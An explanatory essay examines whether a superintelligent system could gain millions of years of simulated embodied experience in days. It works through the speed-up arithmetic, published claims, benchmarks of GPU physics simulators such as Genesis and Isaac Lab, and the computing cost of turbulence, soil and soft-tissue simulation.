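# Compressing millions of years of experience into days through simulation

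## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

Simulated experience is the sequence of observations, actions and outcomes that a program goes through in a computer-generated world. Robotics researchers rely on it because practice in the real world is slow and breaks things. A simulated robot can fall ten thousand times without damage, and a computer can run the robot's world faster than real time, in as many parallel copies as the hardware can hold. Some people conclude from this speed and parallelism that a superintelligent system could gather millions of years of bodily experience in days.

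An *agent* is a program that observes a world and acts in it. Its *policy* is the part, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. In a simulated four-legged robot, for example, the policy might take the joint angles and the tilt of the body as input fifty times a second and output a command for each motor. An agent is *embodied* if it has a body, real or simulated, that senses a physical world and acts on it. The four-legged robot is therefore embodied, unlike a chess program.

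*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. The programmer picks the reward, such as a point for every metre a robot moves forward. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, and a learning algorithm adjusts its network to make the actions that earned points more likely. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, likens this to operant conditioning in psychology.

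The strong form of the claim is that a superintelligent system gains millions of years of embodied experience in days *and becomes correspondingly skilled*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reserves the word "superintelligent" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and does so in a year or less.

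The strong form bundles together three claims, and any of them could be false while the other two are true:

1. **Computation.** Hardware can produce that many simulated seconds in a few days, in a world detailed enough to be worth practising in.
2. **Learning.** The system can turn the experience into skill at the same pace. The word "correspondingly" does a lot of work here, since it presumes some exchange rate between years lived and skill gained, and nothing guarantees that the millionth year teaches as much as the first.
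3. **Truth.** What the system learns holds in the real world.

Board games make it easy to overlook the claim that simulated experience is true to the real world, because a program that follows the rules of Go is playing real Go. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. A simulated kitchen, by contrast, only approximates a real one, and a skill that depends on errors in the approximation will fail in a real kitchen. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the *reality gap*. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee bases his case against the whole idea on a related point, that an accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data to build.

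### A million years in ten days

People state the claim in years per hour, in lifetimes, or as "a million times faster", so comparing the versions takes a common unit. The *serial speed-up* is the number of seconds that one simulated copy lives through per second of real time. The *aggregate speed-up* counts all the copies that run at once:

aggregate speed-up = number of copies × serial speed-up

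A thousand copies, each running at five times real time, have an aggregate speed-up of 5,000 and produce almost fourteen years of experience a day.

The reference case from here on is one million simulated years in ten days. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so a million years have 3.16 × 10¹³. Ten days have 8.64 × 10⁵. Dividing the one by the other gives an aggregate speed-up of about 36.5 million. (Or, skipping the seconds: 365 million days have to fit into ten.)

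This reading is conservative, because "millions" means more than one million and "days" could easily mean fewer than ten. Compressing three million years into three days would require a factor of about 365 million, ten times the previous figure.

### Who says what

The strong form of the claim is hard to find in print. People have published weaker claims, some of them about related subjects, and these are easy to confuse with one another.

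The most dramatic example is a 2012 thought experiment by Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence and a co-author of the DeepMind report. As Genewein and colleagues retell it, digital minds live in a purely computational world which they keep improving. They still need the physical world, but only for more computers to support more minds and richer simulations. Death matters little to them, because a perfect backup can take over. As progress inside accelerates towards a singularity, the only change they notice may be that the outside world seems to slow down tremendously. Genewein and colleagues give no figure for this slowdown. If the speed-up in the reference case were entirely serial, an insider would live through about fourteen months for each second that passed outside.

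The claim about truth largely doesn't apply to Hutter's scenario, because the insiders live in the world they experience, and it need not resemble ours. But a system that is supposed to leave the simulation and repair a water pump needs experience that matches our world.

Genewein and colleagues make a much more modest claim in the DeepMind report. They write that societies of AI systems could adapt faster than human ones because "many lifetimes worth of experience can be rapidly simulated or replayed" to turn an existing system into a specialist, which its operators can then copy as needed. They don't say how many lifetimes or how rapidly. A million years is 12,500 lifetimes of eighty years, but a reader could accept their whole sentence while expecting only a few dozen. Their claim also includes replay, which may teach a system more but adds no new experience.

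The sentence follows from a list of six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power:

- faster input and output;
- faster internal processing;
- larger working memory and better memorisation;
- independence from any particular machine;
- lossless copying, of memories as well as code;
- high-bandwidth sharing of what each copy has experienced.

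Three of these bear directly on simulated experience. Faster processing can come from quicker sequential computation or from more parallel computation, which correspond to serial speed-up and number of copies. Lossless copying supplies the copies, and sharing lets them pool what they learn. If the copies are alike, they can average the numerical corrections that the learning algorithm makes to each network, without having to explain anything to one another. One limitation, also on the list, is that a record of what another agent saw and did can lack the causal information a learner needs to make its own decisions. The paper also stresses that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that there are theoretical limits on how much any learner can extract from given data.

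When the physics simulator Genesis was released in December 2024, Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia who had made a minor contribution to it, wrote that "One hour of compute time gives a robot 10 years of training experience." Slashdot's *New Physics Sim Trains Robots 430,000 Times Faster Than Reality* reproduces his post. Ten years an hour is an aggregate speed-up of about 88,000 times, roughly a fifth of the 430,000 in the headlines. At Fan's rate, ten days of computing would yield 2,400 years of experience, and a million years of experience would take more than eleven years. Fan was also writing about robots learning to walk or pick things up, which is a narrower subject than a superintelligence.

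The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* quotes Fan's argument for the claim about truth. He argued that if an AI can control a thousand different robots through a million skills in a billion different simulations, the real world may be just one more variation, and the policy may simply work there. Fan himself used the word "may," and he granted that tasks requiring dexterity and a lot of physical contact remain hard to simulate. Those tasks include much of what people do with their hands.

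Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, has raised the most money for an idea of this kind. David Silver started it after leading the research on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at Go. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn, and intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026) calls the goal a "superlearner". Stanciuc noted that the company had no product in June 2026.

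In the WIRED interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver said he plans to get from Go to the real world by placing agents inside simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and collaborate. He was reluctant to say what the simulations would look like, and the plan as described there includes no speed-up. He also argued that a system that starts out believing the earth is flat will keep believing it, however much it improves its own code, unless it can interact with the real world. This is a good argument for learning from experience rather than text, but it supports simulation less well, because a simulator would reproduce its builders' false beliefs.

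Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Silver's closest intellectual ally, appears to see the difficulty. He and Silver predicted an "Era of Experience" in which what agents learn for themselves far outgrows human data, as The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* summarises. But Sutton also holds what he and Khurram Javed call the "big world hypothesis", set out in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator.

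Some related claims get confused with these. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that argues for very high limits to machine intelligence, concerns the speed of thought. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so even if a thousand transistor operations in a row were needed to match one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The page does mention minds that copy themselves and trade experiences, but a machine doesn't gain bodily experience just by thinking faster. It also needs a world that runs at a matching speed. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* comes closest to the strong form's timescale. It finds it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks, but this claim is about how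 soon capability could arrive and doesn't include a count of simulated years.

Other claims are looser. In an essay from his *Mediocre Computing* series, Venkatesh Rao suggests that an AI can log historical experience at "decades per week", or perhaps "centuries per hour". He admits to making up the "data ages" he assigns to chess champions elsewhere in the essay. The title of a 2024 TED podcast episode with Nvidia's Rev Lebaredian, *How AI robots learn just like babies*, also includes the phrase "a million times faster".

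Converted to the common unit, with one decade or one century where Rao has the plural, the figures compare as follows.

| Statement | Speed-up | Years in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Rao, a decade per week | about 520 | 14 |
| If Anyone Builds It, speed of thought only | 10,000 | 270 |
| Fan's ten years an hour, in Slashdot | 88,000 | 2,400 |
| Genesis's headline speed, in The Decoder | 430,000 | 11,800 |
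| Rao, a century per hour | 880,000 | 24,000 |
| Title of the TED episode | 1 million | 27,400 |
| Reference case | 36.5 million | 1 million |

Even the figure in the podcast title falls short of the reference case by a factor of 36. This gap does not refute the claim, because a buyer with enough money can run more copies on more machines, but it would be wrong to cite Fan's sentence as if it already described millions of years in days.

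### A million short lives or one long one

An aggregate speed-up doesn't show how the simulated years are divided among copies of an agent. Suppose an agent is learning to run an apple orchard, where a newly planted tree first bears fruit in its fourth year. There are two extreme ways to simulate a million years of this in ten days. A million copies can each live for one year, at a serial speed-up of 36.5, but none will see a tree it planted bear fruit. Or a single copy can live for a million years, at a serial speed-up of 36.5 million. The aggregate speed-up is 36.5 million in both cases.

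None of the million one-year agents lives long enough to pick an apple from a tree it planted. Together they see a million different springs and make almost every possible mistake with a sapling, so they cover the first year of orchard-keeping thoroughly. The long-lived agent sees harvests, exhausted soil and the blight that comes once in thirty years, and in year 500 it can act on something it noticed in year 12. But it sees only one history, so if its orchard doesn't flood in the first few centuries, it knows nothing about floods during that time.

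A designer can partly compensate for the one-year lives by starting some copies with a tree already in its fourth year, so that they see it bear fruit. But no one-year life will contain the whole chain from a decision at planting to its consequence at harvest, and such long chains are a good part of what people mean by "experience" in a farmer or a surgeon.

If the copies also combine their lessons after every simulated day, each starts the next day with a policy improved by a million days of practice. No human population can pool experience this way. But the pooled system still goes through only 365 simulated days in sequence. If a skill develops in stages, each building on the last, all the stages have to fit into that one year.

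Rao considers a stable town of 10,000 people over a century. That is a million person-years, the same as the reference case, but he guesses that it amounts to about 230 years of distinct experience because everybody lives much the same life. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. The same concern applies more strongly to a million copies of one policy in a million near-identical worlds, because the copies differ from each other even less than the townspeople do.

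The two cases place very different demands on the hardware. A simulator advances its world in slices of simulated time called *timesteps*. With a timestep of a hundredth of a second, each of the million copies has about 0.27 milliseconds of real time to compute each slice, which is an ordinary speed for a simple world. The single long life has 0.27 *nanoseconds* per slice, about one tick of a fast processor's clock, to compute everything that happens in the orchard and everything the agent thinks about it. Adding machines does little to speed up the long life, because each slice can't be computed until the one before it is finished.

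Most proposals would fall between the extremes. If minds lived and thought 10,000 times faster than people, each would experience about 270 years in ten days, and about 3,650 of them would together experience a million years.

### What a simulated second costs

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them. The bill for any amount of simulated experience is then

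total computing = simulated seconds × (cost of the world + cost of the agent + cost of learning)

with each cost in FLOP per simulated second, averaged over the run.

The compute for the world covers the physics and whatever the agent senses, such as camera images. If several agents share one world, this compute is divided among them. The compute for running the agent's policy is the FLOP needed for one decision times the number of decisions per simulated second. The compute for learning is used to update the policy based on what happened. It rises if the algorithm reuses the same experience several times, even though the number of simulated seconds stays the same.

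The reference case has 3.16 × 10¹³ simulated seconds. Each billion FLOP in the brackets therefore adds 3.16 × 10²² FLOP to the total and 3.65 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to the speed the machines must sustain to finish in ten days. The billion is only a round number. Real values for the three terms vary by many orders of magnitude, depending on the detail of the world and the size of the network.

The formula leaves out idle hardware and the time machines spend sending data to one another, so the real cost will be higher. It also gives the same cost for a million short lives as for one long life of the same total length, although the long one may be impossible to run however much is spent.

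The total computation is the sum of what the world, the agent and learning each require, so it depends mostly on the largest of the three. In a hypothetical case, a simulated second takes 1 unit of computation for the world, 10 for the agent and 20 for learning. A simulator that required no computation would then lower the total by about 3 per cent.

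## How a physics simulator runs thousands of bodies at once

Most simulated robots run in a *rigid-body simulator*, a program that treats the world as a set of solid parts that can move, turn and collide but never bend. Cloth, liquids and soft tissue need other methods, which take far more computation. For each free part, the program stores a position, an orientation, a velocity and a rate of spin. It repeatedly updates these numbers to their values a moment later.

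### One timestep

Suppose a robot hand is setting a cup down on a table. In each timestep the simulator goes through five operations:

1. Add up the known forces, such as gravity and the torque of each motor. These give the velocity that each part would have if nothing stood in its way.
2. Find the contacts. A pile of 27 cubes already has 351 pairs that might touch, so a quick test with simple boxes first discards the pairs that are far apart. A slower test then works out where the remaining surfaces meet and how far they overlap.
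3. Solve for the contact forces that keep the parts from passing through each other.
4. Update the motion. Force divided by mass, times the length of the timestep, gives the change in velocity. Velocity times the length of the timestep gives the change in position.
5. Compute what the agent senses (joint angles, touch signals, perhaps a camera image) and the reward.

The third operation is the hardest because surfaces can push but not pull, they push only where they touch, and friction can't exceed a certain fraction of the push. Contacts also affect one another. If the thumb presses harder on the cup, the cup presses harder on the fingers opposite, and the friction changes at each of these contacts. Many engines therefore start from a guess, then correct each contact in turn for a set number of rounds. Any remaining error makes the fingers sink into the cup or the cup jitter.

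*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for training robot hands and explains why these solvers handle grasps so poorly. A grasp has many lasting contacts at once, all close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. A walking robot makes and breaks a few contacts with ground far heavier than itself, and the choice of solver hardly matters on flat ground.

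The simulator usually computes more than one physics timestep for each action the agent takes. Isaac Gym, the Nvidia simulator used by many of the methods in the survey, simulates a Shadow Hand (a five-fingered robot hand) at 120 timesteps per simulated second, and the agent sends the hand 60 commands in that time.

Timesteps have to be short because the calculation ignores whatever happens between them. A cup that falls one metre lands at about 4.4 metres per second. With a timestep of a hundredth of a second it moves 4.4 centimetres at a time, so it can be above a thin tabletop at one step and below it at the next without ever touching it. Careful engines test the path between steps as well, but stiffness causes a second problem. If an engine treats contact as a spring and uses the simple update rule above, the motion stays stable only while

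timestep < 2 × √(mass ÷ stiffness)

For a cup of 0.2 kilograms and a contact stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the longest stable timestep is four milliseconds. With a longer step, each rebound is larger than the last and the cup flies off. Better update rules allow longer steps but often make contacts softer. An older comparison of engines that Abuelsamen cites found that an engine pushed past its stable timestep in effect simulates different physics, in which the hand can no longer hold the object.

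Each step needs the result of the one before. If each step covers a hundredth of a second of simulated time, a simulated year takes 3.2 billion steps, which must run in order no matter how many processors are available.

### Thousands of copies on one chip

But separate copies of the world don't depend on each other. This suits a graphics processor, or GPU, which has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. The simulator keeps the heights of the cups in all 4,096 copies in one long array, and a single instruction lowers every cup.

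Contacts complicate running many copies of a simulation at once, because one copy may have three contacts while another has forty. MJX, a GPU version of Google DeepMind's MuJoCo engine, requires arrays of a fixed size. Abuelsamen notes that its computing time therefore grows with the number of contacts that could occur. Users limit that number by hand for each task.

Much of the gain came from keeping everything on the GPU. OpenAI had trained a Shadow Hand to turn a cube in its fingers in 30 hours, using 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs. Isaac Gym moved the physics, observations and rewards onto the GPU too, and reproduced the result in under an hour on a single A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020.

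As a side effect, copies with identical starts can drift apart. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated a steel ball rolling into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, in 16 copies with the same starting conditions. In three of the seven simulators they tested, the cubes' final positions differed by an average of four to five centimetres between copies. The GPU adds numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding, and each collision magnifies the difference.

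### A satellite that touches nothing

The cleanest published measurement of both kinds of speed-up comes from *SmallSatSim* (Schwartz, Hansson and colleagues, 2026), which describes a toolkit for training free-flying robots that inspect or repair things in orbit. The team ran the basic equations of motion for a small spacecraft, modelled as one rigid body with thrusters, on an A100 GPU. They used timesteps of a hundredth of a second and varied the number of copies from 1 to 4,096.

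A single copy ran at 225 times real time. With 4,096 copies, each ran at 134 times real time, for an aggregate speed-up of about 547,000. Each copy was two fifths slower, but the GPU produced about 2,400 times as much experience in the same time.

The reference case requires 36.5 million times real time, and one GPU provides 547,000, so it would take 67 GPUs for ten days, which a university could rent. Each copy runs at only 134 times real time, however, so in ten days it simulates 1,336 days, or about 3.7 years. The million years would consist of about 274,000 separate runs of that length. Adding GPUs would increase the number of runs but not their length. Even with a GPU to itself, a copy would simulate only about six years in that time.

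The satellite is also about the easiest body to simulate, because it floats freely and touches nothing, so the timestep doesn't need its second and third operations. Schwartz and colleagues built this light version for experiments without contact, and they use MuJoCo when a spacecraft has to dock. The measurement covers only simulation, not policy updates.

### Hands, drawers and cameras

Abuelsamen reports that Isaac Gym simulated 16,384 Shadow Hand robot hands on one A100 at a combined 150,000 steps per second, where a step is one command to a hand. At 60 commands per simulated second, this is an aggregate speed-up of 2,500, less than a two-hundredth of the satellite's on the same model of GPU. At that speed, the reference case would take about 14,600 GPUs.

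Dividing the 2,500-fold speedup among the copies shows that each runs at about 0.15 times real time, slower than a physical hand. All the compression comes from the number of copies. In ten days each hand gets a day and a half of practice, which the simulator splits into short attempts by resetting the scene whenever the hand drops the object. With fewer copies, each would run faster, but the GPU would produce less experience in total.

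Isaac Gym's successor is Isaac Lab, which Nvidia describes in *Isaac Lab* (Nvidia, 2025). Its performance figures use a stricter measure:

frames per second = steps in all copies ÷ (simulation time + learning time)

The measured time includes the learning algorithm's updates to the policy, so these numbers give the speed of the whole training process and are lower than they would be for the physics alone. How much lower depends on the algorithm and the size of the network.

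On eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs with 16,384 copies, Isaac Lab reached over 900,000 frames per second for an arm and hand that grasp and lift an object. It reached over 1.6 million for a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, that opens a cabinet drawer. Converting these to multiples of real time takes an assumption about how much simulated time a frame covers. At a sixtieth of a second, as for the Shadow Hand, the aggregate speed-ups are about 15,000 and 27,000 for the eight GPUs together. The reference case would then need roughly 19,500 GPUs for the grasping task or 11,000 for the drawer. (If a frame covers a thirtieth of a second, halve both.)

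In both tasks the agent gets exact positions from the simulator. These numbers fall when the agent uses a camera instead, because rendering images usually takes more computing than the physics. Nvidia's tests of a vision-guided hand used images of only 64 by 64 pixels. Isaac Lab's most realistic camera type ran out of memory beyond 48 cameras on a GPU with 96 gigabytes, though two simpler types scaled to several thousand.

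ManiSkill3, a simulator with fast rendering, is a more favourable example. According to Abuelsamen, its developers report a little over 30,000 frames per second with colour, depth and object labels on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. At 60 frames per simulated second, this is about 500 times real time, and the reference case would need about 73,000 of these cards. The test used random actions instead of a policy and did not include the reward calculation.

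Conversions like these are rough. To compare two figures properly, a reader needs to know the number of copies, the GPU, the timesteps, the number of solver rounds, and whether the measurement includes rendering and learning. Abuelsamen found that almost nobody reports all five.

### The 430,000 times of Genesis

Genesis's developers claimed in December 2024 that it ran at 430,000 times real time. They based this on a speed of 43 million frames per second, with each frame covering a hundredth of a second of simulated time. At that speed, an hour of computing would give 49 years of experience, rather than the ten years in Jim Fan's post.

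At the release, The Decoder already reported that the speed applied to "simple simulations". The scene was a single Franka arm, simulated on an RTX 4090 in what the developers call a static setting. The arm held its position and had nothing to pick up, so the contact solver had very little to compute.

Stone Tao, a developer of the competing simulator ManiSkill, soon published a re-test. The argument came to centre on grasping, where the critics' figure was 150 times slower than Genesis's claim. That would be about 290,000 frames per second, or 2,900 times real time, which is close to Isaac Gym's result for the Shadow Hand. The Genesis developers disputed the critics' figure and published their test scripts, along with a longer series of benchmarks with moving arms, arms that can collide with themselves, and hands that shake the object they hold.

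Both sides had a stake in the result, so a July 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues is useful. They ran seven simulators on one mid-range gaming card, an RTX 5070, with the same 0.01-second timestep and no rendering. In one scene, a Franka arm moved towards random positions. In the other, a block of 27 cubes fell to the floor. The table converts their results for five of the simulators, at the largest number of copies each could run.

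| Simulator | Lone arm, aggregate | Lone arm, per copy | 27 cubes, aggregate | 27 cubes, per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 111,000 | 0.85 | 223 | 0.11 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 35,400 | 0.07 | 1,660 | 0.81 |
| MJX | 19,100 | 0.04 | 53 | 0.10 |
| Isaac Lab | 18,500 | 0.56 | 4,700 | 1.15 |
| ManiSkill | 1,490 | 0.05 | 740 | 0.18 |

Genesis does very well with the lone arm, running at a quarter of the headline speed on a weaker card, with an arm that actually moves. An hour of computing yields almost 13 years of simulated time, so Fan's figure of ten years was about right for an arm moving in empty space. With the cubes, the same software on the same card yields nine days per hour, which is slower by a factor of 500.

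Memory accounts for part of this. Zhang and colleagues measured about 50 kilobytes for each arm and almost four megabytes for each set of cubes, so the card held 131,072 copies of the arm but only 2,048 of the cubes. At these rates, the reference case would need about 330 cards for the arm and 163,000 for the cubes.

Genesis's documentation page *Why a new simulator* also claims speeds 10 to 80 times those of other GPU simulators, including Isaac Lab and MJX. Genesis was about six times as fast as either of them in the arm test, but Isaac Lab was 21 times as fast as Genesis in the cube test.

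A simulator can also be fast because its physics is wrong. Madrona, an engine built for very large numbers of simple agents, ran the falling cubes fastest, at 4,800 times real time. But when Zhang and colleagues rolled the ball into the stack, Madrona's cubes ended up an average of two metres from the real ones, because the simulated floor had too little friction to stop them.

The speed claims for later versions of Genesis are more modest. Abuelsamen found that the project's current description gives no speed figure. Genesis AI, the company that grew out of the project, announced version 1.0 in May 2026 in *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics, Genesis World 1.0* (2026). The company claims that its rebuilt compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, makes robot benchmarks run up to 4.6 times faster. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier version, so the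 table may understate what Genesis can do now.

According to the same announcement, the company uses the simulator every day to test its robot-control models on hundreds of tasks, with hundreds of attempts at each. One pass through these tests would take a physical robot more than 200 hours but takes less than half an hour in simulation. That is roughly 400 times real time for the whole system, including camera images and the control model, and about a thousandth of the speedup that made Genesis famous.

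### The engines of 2026

The most important new engine is probably Newton, which Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Disney Research founded. Version 1.0 appeared in 2026. Nvidia's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* explains that users can choose among several solvers without changing the rest of the program. One handles robots whose legs contain closed loops of linked bars, another handles cables and cloth, and MuJoCo Warp, a rewrite of MuJoCo for GPUs, handles ordinary robots. Isaac Lab can now also run on Newton, so Abuelsamen points out that readers can no longer tell which physics engine produced a result if the paper names only Isaac Lab.

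Nvidia claims that MuJoCo Warp runs 252 times as fast as MJX for walking robots and 475 times as fast for robots that handle objects. Zhang and colleagues measured speedups of 1.9 times for the lone arm and 31 times for the cubes. The tests used different scenes, versions and GPUs, so both sets of results may be accurate. In each set, the speedup is larger for the scene with more contacts, as expected if MJX's computing time goes to contacts that never happen.

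Two smaller projects address specific bottlenecks. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) computes contact forces analytically, which is meant to make scenes with many contacts run well on a GPU. *GS-Playground* (2026) combines its own parallel physics engine with photorealistic images because, according to the paper, existing simulators have prioritized fast physics over the robot's visual input.

### What better software could still gain

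A GPU simulator runs each timestep as many small programs, called *kernels*, and starting each one takes time no matter how little it does. Genesis AI writes that at scale this overhead exceeds the time spent computing inside the kernels. Its compiler records the whole timestep as a single unit that the GPU can run without waiting for further instructions, which contributes to the factor of 4.6.

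The CPU also slows the simulation. In Isaac Lab it still sets masses and friction coefficients, and parts of the physics and the training loop depend on the speed of a single CPU core. Nvidia found that on the drawer task, one gaming GPU with a very fast CPU nearly matched two RTX Pro 6000s in a server. It lists removing these bottlenecks as a goal for later releases.

When a simulator runs only one copy, overhead can take up almost all of the running time. Schwartz and colleagues' simulation of a single satellite runs at 225 times real time with 100 timesteps per simulated second, so each timestep takes about 44 microseconds. The equations for one rigid body need perhaps a few hundred arithmetic operations, which an ordinary processor core could finish in about a tenth of a microsecond. A program written for that one satellite might therefore run a few hundred times faster, at nearly 100,000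 times real time. In ten days it would simulate about 2,700 years, or 1/365 of the single million-year life, and even that speed depends on the satellite never touching anything.

For a robot that touches things, such as the Shadow Hand, simulating the physics ten times faster would cut the number of GPUs needed from 14,600 to 1,460. The reduction for a full training run would be smaller, because physics is only part of the work. Abuelsamen reports that in training runs on MuJoCo Playground, a set of robot tasks built on MJX, physics takes only a few per cent of the time and updating the policy takes most of it.

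## What a more detailed world costs to compute

Policy updates took most of the time in the MuJoCo Playground runs because simulating rigid robots on rigid ground took little computation. With soil, liquids or soft tissue, simulation takes most of the time instead. *CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for surgical robots and reports its speed with and without learning. The two speeds were close for most of the more computationally demanding tissue and fluid tasks, so simulation took nearly all the time in those tasks.

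### Halving the cells

To simulate water, air or heat, a program usually divides space into small cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as pressure and velocity. Halving the width of the cells doubles their number along each of the three dimensions, so the program has eight times as many to compute. The timestep usually has to halve as well. In a simple scheme, a cell exchanges information only with its neighbours in each timestep, so if a wave crosses two cells in one step, the calculation can't track it and fails. With eight times as many cells and twice as many timesteps, the simulation takes sixteen times as much computation.

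At this rate, going from centimetre cells to millimetre cells multiplies the work by 10,000. The work can grow even faster for heat conduction, because the simplest update rule requires the timestep to shrink with the square of the cell width. Halving the cell width then multiplies the work by 32.

Extra cells can be divided among more machines, but extra timesteps have to run one after another, so finer detail lowers the serial speed-up even with unlimited money.

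### Turbulence

How small the cells must be depends on what happens in the fluid. Water that flows past a hand breaks up into eddies, which break up into smaller eddies, until viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) turns the motion into heat. The *Reynolds number* determines how far this goes:

Re = speed × size ÷ kinematic viscosity

Speed and size are those of the large eddies, and kinematic viscosity is viscosity divided by density. According to the standard theory, set out in *Anomalous Scaling of Structure Functions and Dynamic Constraints on Turbulence Simulations*, the smallest eddies are smaller than the largest by a factor of Re^(3/4). A grid that resolves them needs about Re^(3/4) cells along each side, or Re^(9/4) in total. The number of timesteps also grows as Re^(3/4), so

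work ∝ Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³

Doubling the Reynolds number takes eight times as much computation, which *Influence of the spatial resolution on fine-scale features in DNS of turbulence* (2014) describes as nearly an order of magnitude.

Suppose a robot washing dishes moves its ten-centimetre-wide hand through the water at half a metre per second. If the largest eddies have the size and speed of the hand, the Reynolds number is about 50,000 and the smallest eddies are 0.03 millimetres across. Resolving them in a ten-centimetre cube of water takes 37 billion cells and about 17,000 timesteps per simulated second. At a guess of 1,000 FLOP per cell and timestep, each simulated second takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the reference case needs 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. That would require 23 million supercomputers of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each, roughly the class of the largest scientific machines. The eddies probably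 move more slowly than the hand. If they move at a fifth of its speed, the number of supercomputers falls by a factor of 125, to about 180,000.

Simulating the flow around larger and faster objects takes far more computing. *Computers and turbulence* (Jiménez, 2019) gives values of a Reynolds number based on friction at a surface: about 200 for a flying bird and 40,000 for the fuselage of a medium-sized airliner. The largest simulation of flow between two walls in the survey had reached 5,200. The computing required for such a flow grows as this number to the power of 15/4, so going from the bird's value to the airliner's takes about 400 million times as much. According to Jiménez, computer speed has historically grown a thousandfold every fifteen years, and at that pace an increase this large takes 43 years.

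Fully resolved simulation of the weather is out of reach. *Exactly Divergence-free Hybrid Discontinuous Galerkin Method for Incompressible Turbulent Flows* (2020) puts the range of scales in the atmosphere at more than nine orders of magnitude. Engineers mostly use fully resolved simulation for basic research and to check methods that need less computation. A robot can learn to wash a plate without a simulation of every eddy, so the practical question is how much detail its task requires.

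### Soil and soft tissue, measured

In *Space Robotics Bench*, Orsula, Geist and colleagues (2025) measured how simulation speed falls as the physics gets harder to compute. They ran their framework of simulated space-robot tasks, built on Isaac Lab, on one RTX 4090 with random actions and no learning. A spacecraft landing task exceeded 100,000 steps per second with 1,024 copies running in parallel. Most walking and manipulation tasks, which involve more contact, levelled off at about 15,000 steps per second with 512 copies. A task in which an arm scoops up lunar soil ran at about 40 steps per second, regardless of the number of copies.

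*Learning Tool-Aware Adaptive Compliant Control for Autonomous Regolith Excavation* (Orsula, Geist and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the digging task, reports 50 commands and 250 physics timesteps per simulated second, or five timesteps per command. The 40 steps a second are almost certainly commands, because training runs on the same model of GPU processed five million commands in 71 hours, or about 20 a second with learning included. If the GPU could compute only 40 physics timesteps a second, it would have processed eight commands a second.

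The table also assumes 50 commands per simulated second for the other tasks. It includes two CRESSim-Neo tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and pushing a soft object, both run on the same GPU model. Ou and colleagues give no step length, so the conversion is rougher for those two tasks.

| Task | Steps per second | Aggregate speed-up | GPUs for the reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 2.03 million | 40,600 | 900 |
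| Spacecraft landing | 100,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Walking and manipulation | 15,000 | 300 | 122,000 |
| Pushing a soft object | 8,860 | 177 | 206,000 |
| Digging in lunar soil | 40 | 0.8 | 46 million |

In the digging task, simulation no longer compresses time. A single copy runs at 0.8 times real time, and when sixteen run at once, each runs at a twentieth of real time. Five million commands amount to 28 hours of digging, but training on them took 71 hours, or 218 hours when the agent also received depth images. One physical arm could have collected the same amount of experience sooner, though not in lunar gravity.

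The simulated soil is also very coarse, more like gravel. Orsula and colleagues used 100,000 particles per pile, each with a radius of four millimetres, whereas much real lunar soil is finer than a tenth of a millimetre. Filling the same pile with grains a hundred times smaller would take a million times as many particles, and any shortening of the timestep would add further computation.

Even reading out the result is slow. To reward the agent for the soil it lifts, the program needs the position and velocity of every particle. At 50 commands a second, that is 1.2 gigabytes per second for each million particles. The team therefore computed this part of the reward only once every two seconds, which saved time but made it harder for the agent to learn which of its movements had led to the reward.

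CRESSim-Neo simulates soft materials with a method that takes little computation. It moves particles directly to positions that satisfy rules, such as keeping two particles a set distance apart, instead of computing all the forces between them. Ou and colleagues write that more accurate methods often take too much computation for robotics. They also concede that their simulator models rigid contacts and joints less accurately than an engine like MuJoCo, which can affect grasping.

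### A radio network in the loop

Some simulations also need to model the network that robots communicate over. In *Network-in-the-Loop at Scale*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated fleets of warehouse robots that send reports over a private 5G network. A robot's messages wait longer when its teammates send a lot of data, so the network affects what information each robot has and when. The established simulator, ns-3 5G-LENA, models each packet on CPUs. The team wrote a GPU version, Isaac-Net, which updates all the networks together in half-millisecond slots.

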